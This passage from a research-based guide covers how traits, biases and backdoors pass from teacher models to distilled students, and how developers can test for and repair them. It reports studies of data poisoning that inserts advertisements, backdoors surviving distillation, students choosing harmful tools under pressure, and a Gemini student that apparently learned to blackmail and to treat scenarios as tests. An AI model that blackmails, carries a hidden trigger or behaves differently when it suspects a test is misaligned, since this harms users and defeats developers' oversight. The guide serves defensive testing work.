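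The same reasoning applies to traits nobody planted. If the mathematics teacher is careless about safety only in problems about factories, and no other teacher answers such problems, adding essays and refusals may barely weaken the habit. Having a second teacher solve the factory problems would probably help more. This fits the Gemini experiments, where replacing the answers to role-play prompts did far more than deleting them.

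### A poisoned teacher

A small amount of poisoned data can also affect the student indirectly, through its teacher's training data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied a teacher whose training data included 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25% of the total. One of the biases they tested was inserting an advertisement for an invented shop into summaries of product reviews. The teacher gave biased responses in 69.4% of cases on the targeted task, and a student trained on its answers did so in 76.9%.

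In this version of the attack, neither model showed the bias on other tasks, and both scored about as well as clean models on questions from a standard knowledge test. In another version, meant to spread the bias as widely as possible, it appeared about six times as often in the student as in the teacher on tasks that neither had trained on. The student was also more biased than its teacher when the two came from different model families. On unfamiliar tasks, the rate was 1.6% for a Qwen teacher and 46.8% for its Gemma student. A developer who tested only the teacher on such tasks could easily have judged the teacher safe.

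Chaudhari and colleagues used one teacher at a time, so their results don't show what a pool would do. The 0.25% is a share of the teacher's training data, not the student's. By the time the student trains, about 69% of the teacher's answers on the targeted task are biased. If this teacher wrote a quarter of the review summaries in a pool and the other teachers' summaries were clean, about 17% of the pool's summaries would be biased. If it wrote all of them, about 69% would be biased, however many other teachers supplied mathematics or code.

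Backdoors can also survive distillation. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the teacher only scores the student's own answers.

Routing each prompt to one specialist makes it easier for a poisoned teacher to pass on its bias, because no other teacher gives the student an alternative in that domain. Having several teachers answer the same prompts gives some protection, and a vote such as PATE's gives more, because it limits how much any single teacher can change the result. Both help only if the teachers don't all have the same problem.

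### Teachers with a common ancestor

Suppose each teacher would shift the student by an amount that varies from teacher to teacher with variance σ², and any two teachers' shifts have correlation ρ. With N equal teachers, the variance of the pool's shift is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

If the teachers are independent (ρ = 0), using ten of them reduces the typical size of the shift (its standard deviation) to 32% of what one teacher would cause. If ρ is 0.5, ten teachers reduce it only to 74%, and adding more cannot reduce it below about 71%.

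Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On average, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another, at least roughly twice the rates expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. Two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, agreed 97% of the time.

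More accurate models also shared more of their errors, particularly when both models in a pair were accurate. A developer who picks the highest-scoring teachers may therefore get a less varied pool than one who picks at random. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* cites a 2025 study by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that mixing data from teachers with different biases inhibited subliminal learning, but argues that developers are unlikely to have several equally capable teachers whose biases are unrelated.

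Using teachers from different companies helps less than it might seem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models shared some confident errors, possibly because they had learned the same misconceptions from similar training text, or because the questions were flawed. The comparison was small and exploratory. In one pairing, both models chose the same wrong answer on only 12 questions, and the overlap wasn't statistically significant.

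All these figures concern wrong answers to test questions. Two models could share many factual errors and still treat a risk of injury differently, as Tang and Yen's altered teachers did. But a shared base model can pass on dispositions as well as errors. If three of a developer's four teachers inherited a bad habit from the same base model, and each of the four supplied a quarter of the data, teachers with the habit would supply 75% of the data rather than 25%. At a low sampling temperature, the student might then show the habit almost every time.

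Specialist teachers are the extreme case, since they all start with the tendencies of the base model they share. To dilute those tendencies, the developer needs a source outside that model family, such as human-written answers.

### Correcting a shared bias with known answers

If all the teachers have the same bias, a developer can still correct it when she has examples with reliable answers. Yamamoto and Wainwright's method, residual-as-teacher, uses the teacher to predict the student's errors instead of supplying answers to copy. The method repeats these steps:

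1. Let the student make predictions for examples with known answers, and subtract the known answers to get its errors.
2. Retrain the teacher to predict those errors from the inputs.
3. Have the teacher estimate the student's errors on the new, unlabelled inputs that the student is supposed to learn.
4. Adjust the student's predictions on those inputs to reduce the estimated errors, and fit the student to the adjusted predictions.

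Suppose the right answer is 10, and the teacher's bias makes it always predict only 80% of whatever it has learned. A student that copies it predicts 8. With residual-as-teacher, the teacher estimates the student's error instead. A student that starts at 0 has an error of −10, which the teacher estimates as −8, so the student moves up to 8. Its error is now −2, which the teacher estimates as −1.6, so the student moves to 9.6. After the next round it predicts 9.92. The teacher's bias stays the same, but it applies to an error that shrinks each round.

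Yamamoto and Wainwright proved that, for the family of statistical models they analysed, the student's error falls about as fast as any method could achieve with the same data. They also tested the method with small neural networks and on photographs from ten categories, but not on language models.

The method needs unlabelled inputs, which are usually easy to collect, and labelled examples, which are harder to collect because their answers must be right on average. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if the people who wrote the labels share the teacher's bias, the student's errors will look smaller than they are and the bias will remain. The labelled examples must also be informative about the new inputs. Labels for school mathematics problems wouldn't reveal how the student handles a risk of injury.

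The teacher must also be able to learn the pattern in the student's errors, because it can't supply the correction if it can't tell which cases the student gets wrong. And the developer has to retrain the teacher, which she usually can't do in this way with a closed commercial model.

For values, the labels are the main obstacle. To correct a pool of teachers that all accept too much risk, the developer would need situations in which people had already decided how much risk was acceptable. She could train the student directly on those decisions, so residual-as-teacher would be worth the extra work only if the teacher could extend the correction to situations that nobody had labelled.

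## Testing the student and correcting what it inherited

No method of keeping a trait out of the training data is certain to work, so the developer also has to test the student. Suppose her student, trained on all three teachers, avoids harm in 40% of test scenarios. She can't tell from that figure alone whether the mathematics teacher made it careless, whether any teacher's solutions would have had the same effect, or whether it did this badly before training. To find out, she needs to compare it with other models.

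### The order of the tests

1. Measure each teacher on the disposition, using the same scenarios and settings as for the student.
2. Train comparison students from the same starting model on the same questions, with answers from a different teacher.
3. Measure the student as it was before training.
4. Test all the students on situations unlike the training data.
5. If the student has an unwelcome disposition, replace one teacher at a time and retrain to find the source.

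Testing the teachers takes little effort and may reveal a problem before any training starts. But a good result doesn't prove that a teacher is safe, because a poisoned teacher can show a bias on unfamiliar tasks far less often than its student does.

Students being compared need to train on matching questions. If a careless teacher fails more of the hard questions and the developer drops the failed answers, that teacher's student will train on easier questions than the comparison student. Konig and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the prompts for which both the steered and unsteered versions of a teacher gave usable answers.

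### Why the untrained student is not enough

Comparing the student only with itself before training mixes the effect of learning from any similar teacher's answers with the effect of this teacher's disposition. This is why Tang and Yen's Granite student could seem to improve with the harm-accepting Qwen teacher, even though it ended up 16.6 points less careful than it did with the original Qwen teacher.

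A student can also seem to have inherited a trait when it hasn't. Qwen2.5-7B became 4.5 points less careful after learning from the harm-accepting Mistral teacher, but it became 8.6 points less careful after learning from the original Mistral teacher, so the first teacher's acceptance of harm doesn't explain the drop. Qwen2.5-7B also complied with more harmful requests after learning from any of the three Qwen teachers, so their different dispositions can't explain the rise.

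The untrained model's score is still useful because it shows whether the training as a whole made the model worse, which matters to users whatever the cause.

### Choosing and scoring the situations

The tests should cover the kinds of task on which a teacher misbehaves, as well as the subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a student's misalignment matches its teacher's more closely by task than by subject. If a teacher gives reckless investment advice, the student's medical advice may therefore be a bigger worry than its summaries of financial news.

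A single safety score can also mislead, because a distilled model can do worse on some safety measures and better on others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, stereotyped answers were about twice as common in the distilled models (10.5% against 4.9%), while toxicity was only slightly higher (20.3% against 17.7%). In one test of leaking private information, the distilled models had a much lower leak rate (49.7% against 96.5%).

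Behaviours that depend on a trigger need separate tests. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers with a backdoor refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained on their output probabilities could inherit much more. A developer who trains on probabilities therefore has more reason to vary the wording, format and opening instructions of her tests, although she may still miss the trigger.

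A forced-choice test should present its options in shuffled order, because a student can inherit its teacher's preference for a particular answer letter. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found that this happened in 7 of 8 models, with shifts of up to about 10 points. If the harmful option were always B, a student that had inherited a preference for B would look reckless.

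Asking models to reason before they answer can change which one looks safer. When Tang and Yen asked for a choice without reasoning, untrained Granite avoided harm in 33% of scenarios and untrained Qwen2.5-7B in 17%. When they asked for reasoning first, Granite's rate fell to 24% and Qwen's rose to 35%.

The scoring rule can also change how safe a student looks. PropensityBench, which records whether a model switches to a harmful tool under pressure, counts unfinished scenarios as safe. Under that rule, Granite chose the harmful tool in 67.9% of scenarios with the harm-avoiding teacher and 74.6% with the harm-accepting one. If unfinished scenarios counted as failures, both students would score between 94% and 98% under five of the six kinds of pressure, and most of the difference would disappear. Qwen2.5-7B with the original teacher looked safest at 0.8%, but it called any tool in only 3.6%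 of scenarios. The developer should report how often each student called any tool, and its score under both rules.

A student may also recognise a scenario as a test and act differently than it would in real use. Comparing two students removes this problem only if both react to tests in the same way, and one may have inherited a stronger tendency to treat scenarios as fiction. Google DeepMind suspects that its Gemini student inherited such a tendency and that this led it to blackmail. The developer can search the students' written reasoning for remarks about being tested and rescore the students without those scenarios. But a student can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the developer should also use situations adapted from real work.

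### A paired test

Suppose students A and B face the same 500 scenarios. A avoids harm in 275 of them and B in 200.

| | B avoids harm | B accepts harm |
|---|---|---|
| A avoids harm | 155 | 120 |
| A accepts harm | 45 | 180 |

The students disagree on 165 scenarios, of which 120 favour A and 45 favour B. The gap is

(120 − 45) / 500 = 15 percentage points

McNemar's test asks whether the disagreements are too lopsided to be chance. If the students were equally careful, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The statistic is

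(120 − 45)² / (120 + 45) = 5,625 / 165 ≈ 34

The test statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time, and 34 less than once in 100 million. Using the same scenarios for both students also reduces the standard error of the gap between them to about 2.5 points, compared with 3.1 if each student had faced its own 500 scenarios.

The test shows that these two students differ, but not that their teachers caused the difference. When Tang and Yen retrained students on the same teacher's answers with different random seeds, harm avoidance differed significantly in 5 of 12 comparisons, by 4 to 9 points. The developer should train several students per teacher, perhaps three, with different seeds, and check that the gap between the two teachers' students stays in the same direction and is larger than the differences between seeds.

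She also needs to allow for the number of comparisons, since 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average when nothing differs. Tang and Yen used Holm's correction. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

### Measuring how much passed on

A gap of 15 points means more if the teachers were 20 points apart than if they were 80 points apart. Konig and colleagues therefore divide the difference between the students by the difference between the teachers:

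transfer ratio = (altered teacher's student − original teacher's student) / (altered teacher − original teacher)

A ratio of 0 means that nothing passed to the student, and 1 means that everything did. Each score in the experiment is the percentage of 100 jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful answer. With the strongest steering, the Qwen teacher's score rose 88 points, from 4% to 92%. Its student scored 60%, which is 54 points higher than the 6% scored by the original teacher's student, so the ratio is 54/88, or 0.61.

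The ratio is unreliable when the teachers hardly differ. With the weakest steering, the Qwen teacher's score rose from 4 prompts to 5, and the student's was 7 instead of 6. The resulting ratio of 1.00 looks like complete transfer but rests on a single prompt in each comparison. The 0.61 is also imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.72 counting only the uncertainty in the student's 60%.

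The ratio can also change as a teacher gets worse. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.07 to 0.25 as the share of prompts the teacher answered harmfully rose from 45% to 94%. A test with a mildly altered teacher would therefore have underestimated the risk from a badly altered one.

A trait confusion matrix shows whether each student picks up its own teacher's trait in particular. The developer trains one student for each of several teachers with known traits, then tests every student for every trait. The invented figures below show changes from the untrained student, in percentage points.

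| Student's teacher | Harm acceptance | Flattery | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | +14 | +6 | +3 |
| Flattering | +5 | +12 | +2 |
| Overconfident | +6 | +7 | +5 |

All three students became more flattering, so some of the flattering teacher's +12 probably comes from the training itself. A simple statistical model allows for this:

change = overall average + student effect + trait effect + γ (matching cells only) + noise

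In a complete table, γ is the average of the matching cells minus the average of the others. Here γ is 10.3 − 4.8 = 5.5 points, which suggests that traits passed from particular teachers to their students.

The average can hide a trait that barely passes on, such as overconfidence here. Related traits also make the results harder to interpret, because a student that turns its teacher's habit into a similar one will score in the wrong column. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of traits, so ten traits need 100 tests.

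### Finding the source

If the teachers are unaltered, the developer can retrain the student once for each teacher, leaving out that teacher's answers. She should have the other teachers answer the questions that teacher had answered instead of deleting them, because replacing answers had a far larger effect than deleting prompts in the Gemini experiments.

Suppose a student trained on data from all the teachers avoids harm in 40% of scenarios. Leaving out the mathematics, essay and refusal teachers one at a time changes this to 52%, 41% and 37%, respectively. The mathematics teacher probably lowered the student's score, while the other two differences are small enough to come from random seeds. This method will therefore probably miss a teacher that supplies a tenth of the data and shifts the student by a point or two. It can also miss a trait that two teachers share, since the student can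 still learn it from the one that remains. Leaving out all the teachers with a common base model at once would help detect shared traits.

So far, the developer can find only dispositions she has thought to test for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to look for unknown ones. One teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the student on each. A trait that passes on whatever the task should change every copy's weights in much the same way, while the skills should vary. The method estimates the direction of the trait as

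S⁻¹ × (average weight change)

where S is the covariance matrix of the weight changes across datasets. Suppose four datasets move the student by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 in the direction of a skill. The average change, 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, points mostly at the skill. These two sets of numbers are uncorrelated, so applying S⁻¹ just divides each average by its variance. That gives 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait and 5/9 = 0.56 for the skill, and the result points almost entirely at the trait.

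The developer can then subtract the change in that direction, or exaggerate it to see what it does. In tests with animal preferences, where the teacher and student shared a base model, exaggerating the change made the student mention the animal in unrelated answers, and subtracting it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

The calculation always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure. They also argue that missing an unevenly transferred trait is mostly harmless, because such a trait won't appear reliably in the student. The Gemini result is a reason to doubt this, because the student learned to blackmail from role-play prompts that made up about 5% of its data.

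Other tools for inspecting a model's internal activity may work less well on students. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They distilled these models into students from another model family, aiming for each student to show the quirk about as often as its teacher. The quirks were generally much harder to detect with these tools in the students than in their teachers, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that a student inherited nothing.

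### Retraining the student

Tang and Yen tried three repairs on students of the original and harm-accepting Qwen3-32B teachers. Safety SFT trained them on 5,000 responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Generic DPO used pairs of responses to the same prompts, with the safer one preferred. Targeted DPO used 5,000 pairs of decisions in the style of ManagerBench. The preferred decision protected people in half of these pairs and sacrificed cheap property to reach a goal in the other half. The table shows how often each student then avoided harm.

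| Student | Teacher | No repair | Safety SFT | Generic DPO | Targeted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 3.1% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 3.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 4.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

Both kinds of DPO made every student more careful, but neither removed the difference between the teachers. Generic DPO narrowed the gap from 14.6 points to 12.8 for Qwen and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. Granite also became less willing to sacrifice property, so part of its improvement was general caution. Targeted DPO left Granite less cautious about property than generic DPO did, but had no significant effect on how often the students complied with harmful requests.

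Safety SFT made the students much worse. Qwen's accuracy on unseen science questions fell from about 55–58% to 42–43%, and Granite's from 62–64% to about 37%. All four students then complied with at least 60% of harmful requests. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause, but the learning rate was 20 times higher than for DPO, which may have contributed. SFT also teaches a student to reproduce the example responses, including any weaknesses, whereas DPO uses them only to show which of two responses is better.

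Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they tried to remove political leanings. They started with eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democratic majority answers ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT brought every version to neutrality when the new data were 40% to 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and in some training sequences that included GRPO, no data mixture restored neutrality.

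The DPO result follows from the formula given earlier, which multiplies the model's starting odds by a factor that depends on the new data. With balanced data that factor is 1, so the odds stay the same. If a model favours one group's answer by a million to one and β is 0.1, about 80% of the new examples must favour the other group to make the odds even. SFT's target is the share of each answer in the new data, whatever the starting odds, so balanced data pull every model towards even odds.

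The two studies therefore agree more than their rankings suggest. SFT largely replaced the student's old disposition with what the new data taught, while DPO adjusted the disposition it already had. Even in Tang and Yen's experiment, safety SFT nearly closed the gap between students of different teachers, although with scores near zero there was little room for a gap. The studies differed in what the new data taught. Liu and colleagues retrained their models on reworded versions of the test questions, in the same format, and counted neutrality as success. Tang and Yen's safety responses weren't written around choices between a goal and someone's safety, and they counted a higher score as success.

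A useful next experiment would use SFT to train Tang and Yen's students on the preferred decisions from targeted DPO, mixed with science answers to protect their accuracy. That would show whether SFT failed because of the method or the data.

Further training may undo a repair. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the opposing group's answers and measured how many of the answers that had matched the favoured group switched to the opposing group's side. In models that had been through three stages of training, 25% to 28% of those answers switched if the later stages had kept the original leaning, compared with 62% to 83% if the later stages had reversed it. The developer should repeat her tests after any further training, even if the student passed them right after the repair.

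### Choosing a repair

- Change the teacher if replacing its answers removes the problem and another teacher is equally skilled. This has the strongest evidence. Tang and Yen's three students were 6 to 17 points more careful with the original Qwen teacher than with the harm-accepting one, with no significant loss of skill.
- Reweight the sources if the suspect teacher has skills the developer can't replace. Cutting the harm-accepting teacher's share to a quarter left students that didn't differ significantly from those of the original teacher. This is unlikely to help with a backdoor, or with a habit on prompts that only one teacher answers.
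- Filter the data if the trait is visible in the answers, such as an advertisement or an unfinished solution. The evidence is poor for hidden dispositions, since masking removed only part of the gap and rewriting left some of it in every combination tested.
- Retrain the student if its training data are no longer available, or if someone else trained it. DPO is the safer first choice on Tang and Yen's evidence, though it may leave much of the teacher's influence in place. SFT can reset a leaning if its examples show the exact choices the developer wants, but she should try it on a copy and retest accuracy, refusals and harm avoidance before using the result.
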